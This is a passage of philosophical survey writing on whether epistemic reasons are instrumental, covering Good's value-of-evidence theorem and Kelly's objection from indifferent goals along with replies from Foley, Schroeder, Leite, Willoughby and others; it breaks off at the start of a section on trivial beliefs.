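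The guarantee also requires that looking not change the facts. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it. Looking can also do harm when someone has predicted it. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put one dollar in a black box if she expected the chooser to look out of the window first, and two dollars in a white box if she didn't. The chooser thinks the two equally likely. Without looking, they take the white box and expect one dollar. If they look, they become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box. Before looking, they expect only fifty cents from looking and then taking the black box, because looking can't change which box holds the money. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee also fails in games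 where a player's actions alter the probabilities of the states.

The agent has to maximise expected utility in the standard way, too. Some philosophers think it rational to give extra weight to the risk of a bad outcome. On a theory that Lara Buchak developed, an agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but multiplies it by something smaller than its probability, such as the probability squared. Ye applies this to two lotteries:

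| | State 1 (chance 1/6) | State 2 (chance 1/3) | State 3 (chance 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With squared probabilities, A scores about 0.28 and B about 0.14, so the agent prefers A. Suppose they can first learn whether the state is 3. If it is, both lotteries pay nothing. If it isn't, B scores about 1.22 and A about 1.11, so they will switch to B. Looking first therefore means choosing B, which they now think is worse, so they would rather not look. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) attributes such cases to the risk that evidence will mislead, when the possible gains don't offset that risk. Philosophers dispute whether this counts against free evidence or against the theory of risk.

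The proof also assumes that exactly one of the possible results is true. Ahmed and Salow question this with an example that Ye simplifies. An unmarked clock has one hand, which points in one of four directions, numbered here from 1 to 4. A person who glances at it can tell only that the hand is in its actual position or one of the two next to it. If it points to 2, they learn that it points to 1, 2 or 3. They start out thinking the four directions equally likely, and can bet on "odd" or "even", winning 0.4 if right and losing 0.6 if wrong. Without looking, they decline both bets. After looking, they are two-thirds confident of the wrong answer wherever the hand is, so they bet on it and lose. The example requires that people can't always tell what their evidence is. Otherwise they could work out that only a hand at 2 would have given them this evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether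 people can be unable to tell what their evidence is.

### Evidence already in hand

Ayer's bettor already had all the evidence about Eclipse, whereas Good's theorem is about whether to gather evidence. Good saw this difficulty. According to Torsell, he replied that the evidence a person already has is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation, so by the theorem it is worth doing if it takes almost no effort. That is a fair reply about someone deciding whether to search their memory. But the reader who has just seen the sentence about Humphrey no longer has to decide whether to look, only what to believe. Kelly's objection to instrumentalism depends on keeping these two questions separate.

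Pettigrew describes a puzzle that arises when people get evidence they would have chosen not to gather. A scarf is equally likely to be red, rose, peach or orange, and a bet pays 4 if it is rose or peach and loses 6 if it isn't, so its expected value is −1. In a certain light, someone who sees a red or rose scarf learns only that it is red, rose or peach, and someone who sees a peach or orange one learns only that it is rose, peach or orange. As with the clock, they can't tell that this is the evidence they have. Either way, their confidence that the scarf is rose or peach rises to two thirds, and the bet now seems to be worth 2/3. They would rather not look, because they know in advance that looking would lead them to accept a bet they now consider bad. The puzzle is whether they should use their old probabilities or their new ones if they see the scarf by accident. One reason to use the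 new ones is that people should use all their evidence, but Pettigrew replies that Hosiasson's argument was meant to establish this principle, so it can't be taken for granted where the argument fails. He considers several solutions and finds none satisfactory.

Even in ordinary cases, Good's theorem can't show that conditionalising is the right way to respond to evidence, because it assumes that the agent will conditionalise. Pettigrew explains how Peter Brown filled part of this gap in 1976. Brown compared plans for changing one's probabilities after each possible result, and showed that, in the cases the theorem covers, no available plan has a higher expected utility than conditionalising.

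Other plans can tie with conditionalising, however. A walker who ignores the weak forecast leaves the umbrella at home and can expect 6, the same as a walker who conditionalises on it. In the waiting room, every plan ties. Even a plan to conclude that Humphrey had three sisters after reading that he was an only child would serve the reader's later choices equally well.

An instrumentalist could reply that nobody knows which decisions are coming, and that any other plan would do worse than conditionalising in some of them. That is a good reason to adopt conditionalising as a general policy. But the instrumentalist still has to explain how this general reason becomes a reason to believe this particular sentence about Humphrey, the same problem that McGrath's seatbelt example raised for Kornblith.

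## The objection from indifferent goals

Kelly's 2003 paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality*, uses cases like the one in the waiting room to argue that instrumentalism is false. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, calls it the canonical statement of the too-few-reasons objection, which is that instrumentalism finds no reason to believe something in cases where there plainly seems to be one. The argument runs as follows:

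1. If epistemic reasons are instrumental, someone has an epistemic reason to believe a proposition only if believing it would serve one of their goals.
2. There are many propositions about which a true belief would serve none of a person's goals.
3. Someone who comes across strong evidence for one of these propositions has an epistemic reason to believe it.
4. So epistemic reasons are not instrumental.

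The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise only makes explicit instrumentalism's claim about a person's own goals, so most of the dispute is about the second and third premises.

### Offering evidence to other people

Kelly reaches these cases by considering how people ordinarily use evidence. To convince someone that a road is closed, we tell them about the sign we saw, without first asking what they want.

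Advice about means and ends, by contrast, depends on what the person wants. In an example from Sharadin, someone tells a chess player to castle now to avoid checkmate in two moves. The player can reasonably answer that they are sick of the game and would welcome checkmate, which removes the reason to castle. But nobody can get rid of the evidence for the Apollo 11 moon landing by saying they have no interest in space. And when we call it irrational to believe the landing was a hoax, we don't mean it is irrational only for people who share our interests.

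Instrumentalists can explain this, because there is no need to ask if everyone, or nearly everyone, wants to believe the truth. In *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Berker compares this with Kant's view that people give advice about happiness without adding "if you want to be happy" because they assume that everyone does. The explanation is reasonable, so the way we offer evidence doesn't refute instrumentalism on its own. Kelly needs a case in which someone lacks the goal but still has the reason.

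### A person with nothing to gain

Kelly says that he doesn't care which hand Bertrand Russell favoured, whether Humphrey had any siblings, or whether a certain street in Bakersfield, California, is one-way. He doesn't prefer having a true belief about Russell's handedness to having no belief, or even to having a false one. But if he came across strong evidence that Russell was left-handed, he would have a strong reason to believe it.

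Kelly adds that this reason would be no different if he had gone looking for the evidence because he wanted to know. Suppose a biographer of Russell searches an archive for a week and finds a letter that proves Russell was left-handed, and a bored visitor then picks up the same letter. If Kelly is right, the letter gives both of them the same reason to believe it. Instrumentalists must then show that the visitor's reason is as strong as the biographer's, which is harder than showing that the visitor has some reason.

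Describing a case in which a person has no relevant goal takes some care. Stephen Grimm imagines someone who, on a whim, counts the specks of dust on a desk so carelessly that the answer, eighteen, is little more than a guess. Grimm wants to show that we criticise badly formed beliefs even about trivial matters. Berker points out that an instrumentalist can reply that the person became interested in the number once they started counting. A better example is a belief that forms automatically, like that of the reader in the waiting room, who never asked about Humphrey's siblings.

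The belief must also have no indirect effect on the person's goals, since a mistake about one thing can lead to mistakes about others. To rule out such effects, Sharadin imagines waking up with the baseless belief that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's 22nd birthday. A few minutes later a colleague produces irrefutable evidence that it didn't, and the belief goes away. All Sharadin wanted during those minutes was a coffee. Getting one requires true beliefs about filters, money and which shops are open, and it is hard to see how the false belief about Paris could have affected any of them.

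Kelly may care a little about whether Russell was left-handed, despite what he says. Sharadin replies that the objection only requires that there could be a person with no general interest in truth. Moral philosophers use Shakespeare's Iago in the same way to argue against the idea that everyone has some goal that morality serves.

The third premise has critics too. *Against evidential minimalism* argues that someone can have strong evidence for a proposition, fail to believe it, and not be open to any criticism for this. That is plausible of a reader who runs an eye over the sentence about Humphrey and forms no belief either way. It is much less plausible of a reader who takes the sentence in, has no reason to doubt it, and concludes that Humphrey had three sisters. By Kelly's account of his own preferences, he would be no worse off with this false belief than with a true one, so instrumentalism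 seems to imply that there is nothing wrong with it. An instrumentalist who rejects the third premise still has this to explain. (The premise is not just a philosopher's prejudice, since the members of the public whom Müller and Díaz, in *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, surveyed generally shared Kelly's verdict.)

### The unicycles in Mexico City

Worsnip uses a similar example to test each goal an instrumentalist might appeal to. Suppose someone with no interest in the matter sees strong evidence that there are 5,327 unicycles in Mexico City. They now have a strong reason to believe it, and the instrumentalist has to explain which goal that reason comes from.

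Like the reader in the waiting room, they never asked the question, and none of their plans depends on the answer. The remaining candidate is a general goal of believing the truth, whatever the subject. Worsnip doubts that most people have this goal, and adds that if they did, it would give them a reason to find out how many unicycles there are. They have no significant reason to spend their time on that.

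An instrumentalist could resist this last step. Counting unicycles would take a great deal of work, but believing a figure one has just been shown takes almost none. So if someone has a faint interest in truth, the effort might easily outweigh their reason to count the unicycles, while nothing outweighs their reason to believe the figure. But then the reason to believe the figure is also faint, though it seemed strong. A faint interest explains why people should believe the evidence when doing so takes almost no effort, but not why the evidence about the unicycles gives as good a reason as equally strong evidence about something they care about.

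Practical goals raise a further problem, which Worsnip illustrates with someone who gets good evidence that they may soon lose their job. Believing this would help them avoid long-term unemployment, because they would start looking for other work, but it would also set off the anxiety disorder they are trying to manage. If reasons for belief come from practical goals, the goal of avoiding unemployment gives them a reason to believe it, and the goal of managing their anxiety gives them a reason of the same kind not to. Yet there is a sense of "ought" in which the evidence settles what they ought to believe and the anxiety is irrelevant. An instrumentalist who appeals only to practical goals has trouble explaining that sense.

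### When believing does harm

In another of Kelly's examples, he wants not to learn the ending of a film he hasn't seen, rather than being indifferent to it. Côté-Bouchard's version, which Willoughby quotes, concerns Max, who has missed the last episode of his favourite series and plans to watch it after work. A colleague who thinks Max has already seen it shouts that a certain character dies. The colleague is reliable, so Max has strong evidence for something he badly wants not to believe. Sharadin gives more serious examples, in which a person would only be devastated to learn that a friend has betrayed them or that they are about to die of an illness.

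Believing what the evidence supports gains a person nothing in a case of indifference, but leaves them worse off in a case of avoidance. The ending is like the villain's name in Schwarz's crime novel example, which the reader was better off not learning even for free. *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?* (Scott 2023) treats indifference and avoidance as separate problems within the too-few-reasons objection. Müller and Díaz leave avoidance out of their study because its structure is different.

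The difference matters because a reply that works for one kind of case may fail for the other. Suppose an instrumentalist says that everyone wants the truth about everything, but other goals sometimes outweigh this one. That would explain how Kelly can want the truth in general and still not want to know how the film ends. But as Berker notes, it doesn't explain his indifference to Humphrey's siblings, because he has no competing goal in that case.

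Suppose the instrumentalist finds some tiny benefit in every true belief. Say the benefit is 1 on some scale, and the harm to Max of a spoiled episode is 50. The reader in the waiting room now has a reason to believe the profile and no reason against it, which seems right. Max has a reason of 1 to believe his colleague and a reason of 50 not to, so on balance he should not believe him. That may be correct about what would be best for Max, but it is a strange thing to say about the evidence, which is as good as the reader's evidence about Humphrey.

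Hannon and Woodard, in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity*, put the difficulty in general terms. If epistemic norms bind us because they are useful, why does it seem improper to break them even when we would benefit from doing so?

Willoughby thinks real examples of either kind are rarer than philosophers suppose. Max probably doesn't want to upset his colleague by refusing to believe him. If we stipulate that he doesn't care about his colleague's feelings, he probably still doesn't want to seem weird. If he doesn't mind that either, he may want a promotion or an invitation to a party, and people who seem weird are less likely to get either. Willoughby accepts that enough stipulations will produce a case in which Max has no relevant goal, but by then Max is very unlike an ordinary person, and our judgments about him may be unreliable.

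This warning is fair in Max's case, but it has less force in the waiting room, where the reader is alone with a magazine and nobody will be offended. Even in Max's case, the colleague would be upset by Max saying that he doesn't believe him, and Max could avoid saying so by groaning and changing the subject, whatever he believed. Willoughby replies, in the 2022 paper on embedded instrumentalism, that most people can't keep up such a pretence for long. That is a reason not to make a habit of disbelieving people, but it leaves open whether Max has a reason not to disbelieve his colleague this morning.

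### Looking for evidence and responding to it

Kelly thinks goals bear on one part of how people should think. Looking for evidence and running experiments are actions, and a person's reasons for doing them depend on what they want, as with any other action. But what the results give people reason to believe does not depend on what anyone wanted. Kelly calls being good at theoretical reasoning a hybrid virtue because it involves responding well to these two very different kinds of reasons.

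The instrumentalist's account of looking for evidence seems right in all of these examples. A person who doesn't care about unicycles has no good reason to count them, and a person who doesn't care about Humphrey has no good reason to look him up. Max has a good reason to put his hands over his ears when he sees his colleague coming. If he is too slow and hears what his colleague says, the only question left is what to believe. Kelly denies that the instrumentalist's account can be extended to that question.

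Instrumentalism can seem obviously true because people looked for most of the evidence they have, wanting to know something. They then have both a goal that a true belief would serve and evidence for that belief, so it is easy to suppose that the goal makes the evidence a reason to believe. In Kelly's examples, people come across evidence without looking for it, so they have the evidence without the goal.

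Flores and Woodard dispute this division, arguing that some norms on gathering evidence are epistemic, not merely practical or moral. If they are right, Kelly has given goals too large a role in inquiry, since someone might be open to epistemic criticism for failing to look into something. But Kelly's argument against instrumentalism would still stand, because it depends on what he says about evidence a person already has, not evidence they have yet to collect.

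### Having a goal and having a reason to pursue it

Berker finds a weakness in how Kelly sets up the argument. In Kelly's example, a person's reason to raise their hand comes from their goal of asking a question. Berker observes that philosophers now more commonly say it comes from the person's reason to ask one. Kelly conflates having a goal with having a reason to pursue it, but people don't always want what they have reason to want.

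Two versions of instrumentalism differ over a diabetic who doesn't care about their health and gets a worrying blood test. On Kelly's version, the person may have no reason to believe the result, because believing it would serve none of their goals. On the version Berker describes, they have a reason to look after their health whether or not they want to, and so an instrumental reason to believe the result. The objection to this version needs a different second premise, that there are many propositions about which a person has no *reason* to want a true belief.

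Kelly can't establish that premise just by reporting that he doesn't care. Still, it seems true of Humphrey's siblings, Russell's hands and the unicycles, because it is hard to think of any reason for someone with no connection to these matters to want to know about them. It is less clearly true of some cases where people avoid knowing something. Someone who is about to die may have good reasons to want to know it, such as the chance to say goodbye, even if they would much rather not know. Max has no comparable reason to want to know how the series ends before he watches it. So Kelly's objection still holds after the correction, but it has to rest on trivial examples and not on everything people happen not to care about.

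### Three claims that cannot all be true

Sharadin, who is an instrumentalist, restates the problem as three claims. Each is plausible, but at least one must be false:

1. The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is universal.
2. The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is instrumental.
3. Instrumental reasons are never universal.

A universal reason is a reason for everybody. Mary's pain, for example, seems to be a reason for anyone to help her. The fact that the Mets are in the playoffs is a reason to buy tickets, but only for people who would benefit from seeing them play. The reason to follow the evidence seems universal, but if instrumentalism is true, it should apply only to people whose goals it serves.

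The third claim is less secure than its "never" suggests, because a reason that came from a goal everyone happened to share would be both instrumental and universal. Instrumentalists who reject the claim therefore try to show that people do have the goals required. Sharadin thinks they can do this only by finding a goal that everybody has or by showing, as Kornblith tried to, that following the evidence serves people whatever their goals are. Either argument must cover every proposition as well as every person, since a shared goal that had nothing to do with Humphrey would still leave the reader in the waiting room without a reason.

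That list of two is complete only if the goals must be the person's own. Other instrumentalists appeal to the goals of groups people belong to, or to goals people ought to have. In both cases, they try to keep the reason instrumental while making it depend less on what a particular person happens to want.

Sharadin's own solution is to reject the first claim. On this view, the reader in the waiting room may have no reason to believe the profile, and instrumentalists should explain why there seems to be one. Willoughby takes the same approach.

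Kelly and Worsnip reject the second claim. This removes the inconsistency, because a reason that doesn't depend on goals can apply to people whatever their goals are. But it doesn't explain why evidence should give anyone a reason to believe something, and instrumentalism at least offered an explanation.

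## Replies that find a goal in every case

Most instrumentalists who have tried to answer Kelly reject the last of Sharadin's three claims, that instrumental reasons are never universal. They look for a goal that a true belief about Humphrey would serve, even for a reader who doesn't care about him. Willoughby calls this position universal epistemic instrumentalism. Its defenders hold that in every possible case where someone seems to have an epistemic reason to believe something, believing it would serve a goal. Willoughby is an instrumentalist himself, but he thinks every version of this position fails.

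### A general goal of believing truths

The simplest suggestion is that everyone wants to believe truths. In a 1987 book on epistemic rationality, Richard Foley described a goal of believing truths and not believing falsehoods now. He thought it may be impossible to lack this goal, if we understand "goal" broadly enough, since "the vast majority of us are intrinsically curious about the world". If that is right, believing the magazine profile serves a goal the reader in the waiting room already had.

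But the vast majority is not everyone, and curiosity usually has limits. Sharadin points out that the reply works only if everyone wants the truth about every proposition all the time. Someone can be curious about birds, their neighbours and the origin of the universe without caring about Humphrey's siblings, though some philosophers think curiosity involves a more general desire for truth. Foley could insist that everyone has the general goal, whatever they say about themselves. But if his only ground were that everyone has a reason to follow the evidence, he would be arguing in a circle, because the goal was supposed to explain why everyone has that reason.

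Worsnip objected that people who wanted the truth about everything would have a significant reason to go and count the unicycles in Mexico City. Foley's wording suggests an answer, since his goal is to believe truths now, and a count that takes a month does nothing for anyone's beliefs at this moment. The goal could therefore give people a reason to believe a figure they have just seen without giving them a reason to look for one. But curious people look things up, and it would be odd to call someone curious who wanted true beliefs at this moment but didn't care whether they learned anything tomorrow. If curiosity is the evidence that people have a general goal of believing truths, the goal should include finding things out, and then Worsnip's objection returns.

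*Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* suggests that when Kelly avoids hearing how a film ends, he is trying to learn the truth about the ending in an especially entertaining way. This is plausible, and it fits Max, who plans to watch his missed episode after work. But this goal gives Max a reason to find out the ending tonight. It doesn't explain why he has a reason to believe his colleague this morning.

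In 2003, Ernest Sosa made the more modest claim that it is at least plausible that we would prefer any belief we have to be true, other things being equal. This avoids the problem of the unicycles, because wanting the beliefs we already have to be true gives us no reason to acquire more. It could also explain what is wrong with concluding that Humphrey had three sisters. It explains less well why the reader should believe the profile, since a reader who formed no belief about Humphrey would have no false belief to regret.

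Willoughby objects that it is just as plausible that everyone would rather win a game of chess than lose it, other things being equal. A player who is sick of the game can ignore advice to castle, but people can't dismiss evidence by saying that they are sick of the subject. If people have a mild preference in both cases, that preference can't explain why we treat the cases so differently. Willoughby also doubts that everyone has the preference for truth. Some people don't want to go on living and some don't like their children, so we would need very strong evidence that everyone shares this attitude to truth.

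### Truths that might turn out to be useful

Another approach needs no special desire for truth. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), a book about how reasons depend on desires, Mark Schroeder explored the idea that a true belief about anything has some chance of helping a person get what they want.

One way a belief might help is through events that nobody foresees. Willoughby gives the example of Max, whose colleague has spoiled the ending of an episode for him. Later that day, someone Max is attracted to might want to talk about the ending, or a radio station might run a competition that requires knowing it. In either case, he would be glad he had believed his colleague.

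A true belief might also help by protecting other beliefs from error. As Sharadin presents the argument, it goes like this:

1. Whatever a person wants, there are some propositions about which a true belief would help them get it.
2. A false belief about any other proposition can lead to further false beliefs, and eventually to false beliefs about the propositions that matter.
3. So a true belief about anything promotes the person's goals at least slightly.

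The second step assumes that our beliefs depend heavily on one another. Schroeder called this "a relatively weak assumption", and it holds in some cases. A reader who concluded that Humphrey had three sisters would have to explain why the profile reported otherwise. They might decide that the magazine is careless, and so ignore a warning on the next page about the brakes on their car.

But the argument works only if every error can spread like this, and Sharadin thinks that is a very strong assumption. The baseless belief about rain in Paris, for instance, made no difference to getting a coffee. Willoughby rules out unforeseen benefits as well. He imagines that Max cares only about finishing work and watching his show, and is rightly certain that an all-powerful god will stop his beliefs about the ending from affecting either.

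A defender might not mind giving up a case with a god in it. Willoughby's main objection, however, also applies to ordinary cases, where the remote possibilities are real. He calls the reasons they provide cheap, and argues that cheap reasons are otiose, meaning that they do no work. Applied to the waiting room, the argument runs as follows:

1. Cheap reasons are supposed to answer Kelly by showing that the reader has a reason to believe the profile after all.
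2. There are also cheap reasons to ignore the evidence. For example, a radio quiz might have a misprinted answer card, so that only callers who think Humphrey had three sisters win. Yet we don't judge that the reader has a reason to believe in three sisters. Anyone who appeals to cheap reasons therefore has to explain why we notice only the ones that favour following the evidence.
3. The explanation can't be that those reasons are cheap, because the reasons we ignore are equally cheap.
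4. A successful explanation would have to identify something else that makes following the evidence special, and this would already explain why we judge that the reader has a reason to believe the profile.
5. So cheap reasons add nothing to the answer to Kelly.

Schroeder tries to explain the difference. Very roughly, he holds that the reasons people have simply because they are doing some task are more important than other easily acquired reasons, and that people have reasons to follow the evidence simply because they are engaged in believing. Willoughby doesn't accept this explanation, but he says that if it is correct, it answers Kelly by itself, because the reader in the waiting room is forming beliefs too.

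Someone could challenge the third step because answer cards are usually right, which makes a true belief about Humphrey more likely to win a prize than a false one. On balance, then, the slight reasons on the two sides favour the evidence instead of cancelling out. This seems correct, but the advantage is still minute. In the earlier quiz example, having read the profile was worth only 0.00001. There is also a slight chance that a bent paper clip on the pavement will come in useful, and perhaps a slighter one that picking it up will do harm, yet nobody thinks a passer-by has a strong reason to pick it up. The defender still has to explain why a tiny advantage seems to give a strong reason to follow the evidence about Humphrey but hardly any reason to pick up the paper clip.

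The defender might reply that reasons this easy to have at least make our judgment about the waiting room true, even if we make it because of something else. Willoughby considers a similar suggestion about a different theory and compares it to Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock that happens to show the right time when someone looks at it. Perhaps, because following the evidence is nearly always useful, we judge that the reader has a reason. If the remote chance of a quiz makes that judgment true, we were right only by luck.

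### Following the evidence as a policy

In a 2007 reply to Kelly, Adam Leite, who is not an instrumentalist, suggested an answer that instrumentalists could give. Accepting a system of norms that approves of believing on good evidence, he suggested, serves a person's goals overall. The norms would approve of such a belief even when it brings no benefit itself. Defenders of this reply don't have to find a use for the truth about Humphrey if accepting the norms is useful overall.

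McGrath's worry in the seatbelt example was that a useful policy gives only a weak reason when nothing is at stake. Willoughby adapts another objection from ethics. Critics of rule consequentialism, the broader view that includes rule utilitarianism, ask what its defenders should say when breaking one of the best rules would do more good than keeping it.

Either following the evidence in the waiting room serves one of the reader's goals or it doesn't. If it does, instrumentalists can already recommend it by considering that case alone, and the policy adds nothing. If it doesn't, any reason the reader still has to follow the policy doesn't come from anything the reader would gain. That reason isn't instrumental, so a policy reply that appeals to it gives up instrumentalism.

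Brad Hooker has defended rule consequentialism against this kind of objection. He thinks the best rules must be ones that people can learn and apply. "Maximise the good" is too hard to apply, and a rule about helping an eighty-three-year-old called Mabel across the street is too specific to be needed often. The best rules are therefore familiar ones like "don't lie", and following them is right even when breaking them would do more good. An instrumentalist could likewise hold that a belief is right if it follows the best policy that people can actually use. Willoughby replies that this gives up instrumentalism, because it makes the belief right whether or not the person has any instrumental reason to hold it.

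Worsnip shows that this is a substantive problem, though it may look like a quarrel about the word "instrumental". The reason still comes indirectly from the reader's goals, since they make the policy a good one. But if all that matters is advancing one's goals, why should the fact that following the evidence usually advances them give anyone a reason to follow it when it clearly won't? Worsnip thinks the question is easier to answer in ethics. Many people accept that we shouldn't act in ways that would be terrible if everyone did the same, and this gives some support to following a good rule even when breaking it would be harmless. Worsnip sees nothing comparable to support the policy of following the evidence.

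Instrumentalists could instead accept that a person's reasons depend on the particular case, and argue that each case affects the person's habits. Someone who ignores the evidence about Humphrey might be slightly more likely to ignore the evidence about their brakes. Willoughby finds this reply promising, and it would give the reader in the waiting room at least a small reason to believe the profile. But it doesn't cover every case. Suppose Max knows he is about to die, has one minute of work left, and lives next door. All he wants is to get home and watch his show without knowing the ending. His habits will hardly matter after today. There is a remote chance that he will live and need them. But there is also a remote chance that blowing raspberries now will help him later, when doing so is the right thing to do, and we don't judge that he has a reason to blow raspberries.

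### Kelly's reply to Leite

Leite also distinguished what a person's evidence supports from what the person has reason to believe. It would be pointless to form an opinion on many subjects, however good the evidence, and he thinks nobody is irrational for not doing so.

Kelly responded in *Evidence and Normativity* (2007), where, according to *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, he denied any gap between having evidence that something is true and having reasons to think it is true. If there were a gap, the reader in the waiting room could say, "I have overwhelming evidence that Humphrey was an only child, but I have no reason to think that he was," which sounds paradoxical. Kelly explains this by saying that evidence is a normative notion, so having evidence for something already involves having a reason to believe it.

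Instrumentalists need an account of evidence on which it becomes a reason for belief only when someone has the right goal. Kelly considers the idea that one thing is evidence for another if the two reliably go together. Suppose that a certain kind of cloud is usually followed by a storm. A hiker who wants to know whether a storm is coming sees one, but doesn't know about the connection. On this account the hiker has both the evidence and the goal, but still has no reason to expect a storm. Kelly admits that this doesn't rule out other accounts, but he thinks it is up to instrumentalists to produce one that works.

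*Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality* replies to the objection by comparing epistemic reasons with financial ones. There is a financial reason to buy a lottery ticket if buying it maximises a person's expected winnings, whatever the person wants. But the person has an actual reason to buy it only if they want the money. Similarly, evidence can support a belief as a means to having the truth about a question, but it gives an actual reason to believe only to people who want that truth. The paper explains the paradoxical sentence by saying that truth is the default goal of believing, much as it is of asserting, so we assume that the speaker has that goal unless we learn otherwise.

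But if this explanation were right, a speaker should be able to remove the paradox by saying they don't have the goal. A chess player can sensibly say, "Castling would save me from checkmate, but I'm sick of this game, so I have no reason to castle." It still sounds wrong to say, "I have overwhelming evidence that Humphrey was an only child, but I don't care about him, so I have no reason to think that he was." The comparison with lottery tickets also can't help show that everyone has a reason to follow the evidence, because the paper accepts that people sometimes lack the default goal.

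### Aims that come with believing

Someone can suppose that Humphrey had three sisters while being sure that he didn't, but it is hard to see how they could believe it while being sure it is false. Many philosophers explain such differences between supposing and believing by saying that belief by its nature aims at truth. This suggests that even a reader with no curiosity about Humphrey takes on the aim of being right as soon as they form a belief about him.

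Kelly thinks that this inference is invalid. In *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, Berker sets it beside the parallel that Kelly offers:

| | Belief | Heart |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | I have beliefs about Humphrey. | I have a heart. |
| Premise | The aim of any belief is truth. | The aim of any heart is to pump blood. |
| Conclusion | So I have the aim of having true beliefs about Humphrey. | So I have the aim of having a heart that pumps blood. |

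Most people want their hearts to pump blood, but this doesn't follow from what hearts are for. A patient may let surgeons stop her heart for an hour during an operation. Pumping blood is still her heart's function during that hour, but she doesn't aim to make it pump.

A defender could object that a heart pumps blood without its owner doing anything, whereas believing is something people do themselves, so its aim must be theirs. Even if this is right, the reader has a reason to believe the profile before having any belief about Humphrey's siblings, so that reason can't come from the belief's aim.

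Côté-Bouchard suggested in 2015 that the goal might come from being an agent. On this suggestion, anyone who acts has the goal of acting for genuine reasons and not merely apparent ones. Someone who walks to a closed café because they think it is open has acted for a merely apparent reason. Following the evidence helps people avoid such mistakes.

Willoughby is willing to grant that agents have this goal. But evidence can be misleading, so following it serves the goal only as a general rule, which brings back the problem with policies. He also argues that if almost everyone had the goal, people would talk about it. People mention wanting to go on breathing when they nearly choke, but hardly anybody mentions wanting to act for genuine reasons. This second argument isn't very convincing, because people who have walked to a closed café do complain that they went all that way for nothing. A more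 serious problem is that the reader in the waiting room won't act on any belief about Humphrey, so it is unclear how a goal about acting could give them a reason to believe the profile.

Sharadin has a more general worry, which comes from the philosopher David Enoch, about appeals to goals that people can't help having. Instrumentalism was attractive partly because it offered a simple explanation of why people should follow the norms of belief, namely that doing so gets them what they want. That explanation is harder to give if a goal comes with being an agent, whether or not a person cares about it.

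### Standards without authority

Another version that Willoughby considers depends on the distinction between authoritative and nonauthoritative reasons that Maguire and Woods (2020) defend in *The Game of Belief*. Authoritative reasons help determine what a person ought to do, all things considered, while nonauthoritative reasons only help determine what is correct by some standard. For instance, castling early might be correct by the standard of winning at chess, but a teacher playing a beginner perhaps ought not to do it until the beginner knows how the pieces normally move.

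Maguire and Woods note that correct beliefs are often useless, such as one about how many times the letter "e" appears in their article. On their view, believing the profile could be epistemically correct even if the reader has no authoritative reason to do so. Willoughby asks whether an instrumentalist could use this view to find a reason in every case, though Maguire and Woods don't present it as a form of instrumentalism.

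He thinks not, because the standard for beliefs has to apply even when following the evidence is of no use, so it can't come from usefulness alone. If nonauthoritative reasons aren't really reasons, the reader still has no reason to believe the profile. If they are, some reasons don't come from usefulness, and instrumentalism is false.

Standards are also too common to explain why evidence seems to give people reasons even when following it is useless. Perhaps evolution gave beliefs a function that sets a standard for them, but it also gave hands a function, part of which is to handle objects skilfully. Willoughby imagines that he will die unless he falls asleep, and that using his fingers would keep him awake. Nobody would feel any need to say that he still has some reason to use them. Willoughby thinks evidence seems different because following it is so useful in general that we come to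 see reasons even in the exceptions. An instrumentalist can give this explanation without mentioning standards, but it explains why we think the reader has a reason without showing that the reader has one.

### Why Willoughby expects every version to fail

Each of these replies tries to find instrumental reasons that Kelly overlooked. Willoughby conjectures that no such attempt will succeed. The extra reasons would have to exist in every possible case, but usefulness normally depends on the circumstances. They would also have to come from goals, not from a rule that applies even when following it serves no goal. And they couldn't be so common that we also have them for trivial acts like blowing raspberries, because then they wouldn't explain why evidence seems special.

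He also points out that almost no norm or tool is useful in every situation. The rules of Twister don't help anyone plan a funeral, and a knife doesn't help anyone lead a meditation. We should therefore expect following the evidence to be useless sometimes too. A supporter of Kornblith might reply that truth is different because every plan depends on some true beliefs. Even if that's so, it doesn't follow that every true belief is useful for some plan, as the universalist needs to show.

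The main evidence for the universalist's claim is our judgment that people have reasons to believe things in cases like the one in the waiting room. Kelly uses the same judgment only to show that the reader has a reason to believe the profile. He doesn't need it to show that the belief would be useless to them, because that was already likely. The universalist has to use the judgment to show that the belief would be useful, and it is hard to see how a judgment about what the reader should believe could be good evidence for that.

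## Replies that change whose goals count

In the replies so far, instrumentalists tried to show that believing the profile of Humphrey would serve some goal the reader in the waiting room already has. Others appeal instead either to goals the reader ought to have, whatever the reader actually wants, or to the goals of the reader's community.

### Reasons to want the truth

In *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen concludes that reasons for belief depend on which truths we have reason to want, not on which ones we happen to want. In one of the paper's examples, aiming to burn down a neighbour's house doesn't by itself give someone a reason to buy petrol. In another, someone about to treat their lawn with a chemical repair kit has a good reason to find out whether the kit harms the environment, even if they have never considered the question.

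He adapts a principle from Niko Kolodny about how reasons pass from aims to means. If a person has reason to pursue an aim, and some step might help achieve it, they have a reason to take that step. The reason is stronger if the aim matters more or the step is more likely to work. Here the aim is a true belief about whether the kit is harmful, and one possible step is to believe that it is. The evidence determines how likely this step is to succeed. So a gardener with good evidence that the kit is harmful has a strong reason to believe it, even if they don't care about the environment. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper's *Instrumental reasons for belief* applies the same principle to an uncle or aunt who is thinking of buying a niece a rubber duck and has good reason to want to know whether it contains harmful chemicals.

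Appealing to the goals people ought to have handles the case of indifferent gardeners, but it is hard to see why the reader ought to want the truth about Humphrey's siblings. Steglich-Petersen acknowledges that trivial propositions are a problem for goals people ought to have as well as for goals they do have. He replies that the evidence about Humphrey doesn't give the reader a reason to believe anything.

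### Minds full of trivialities

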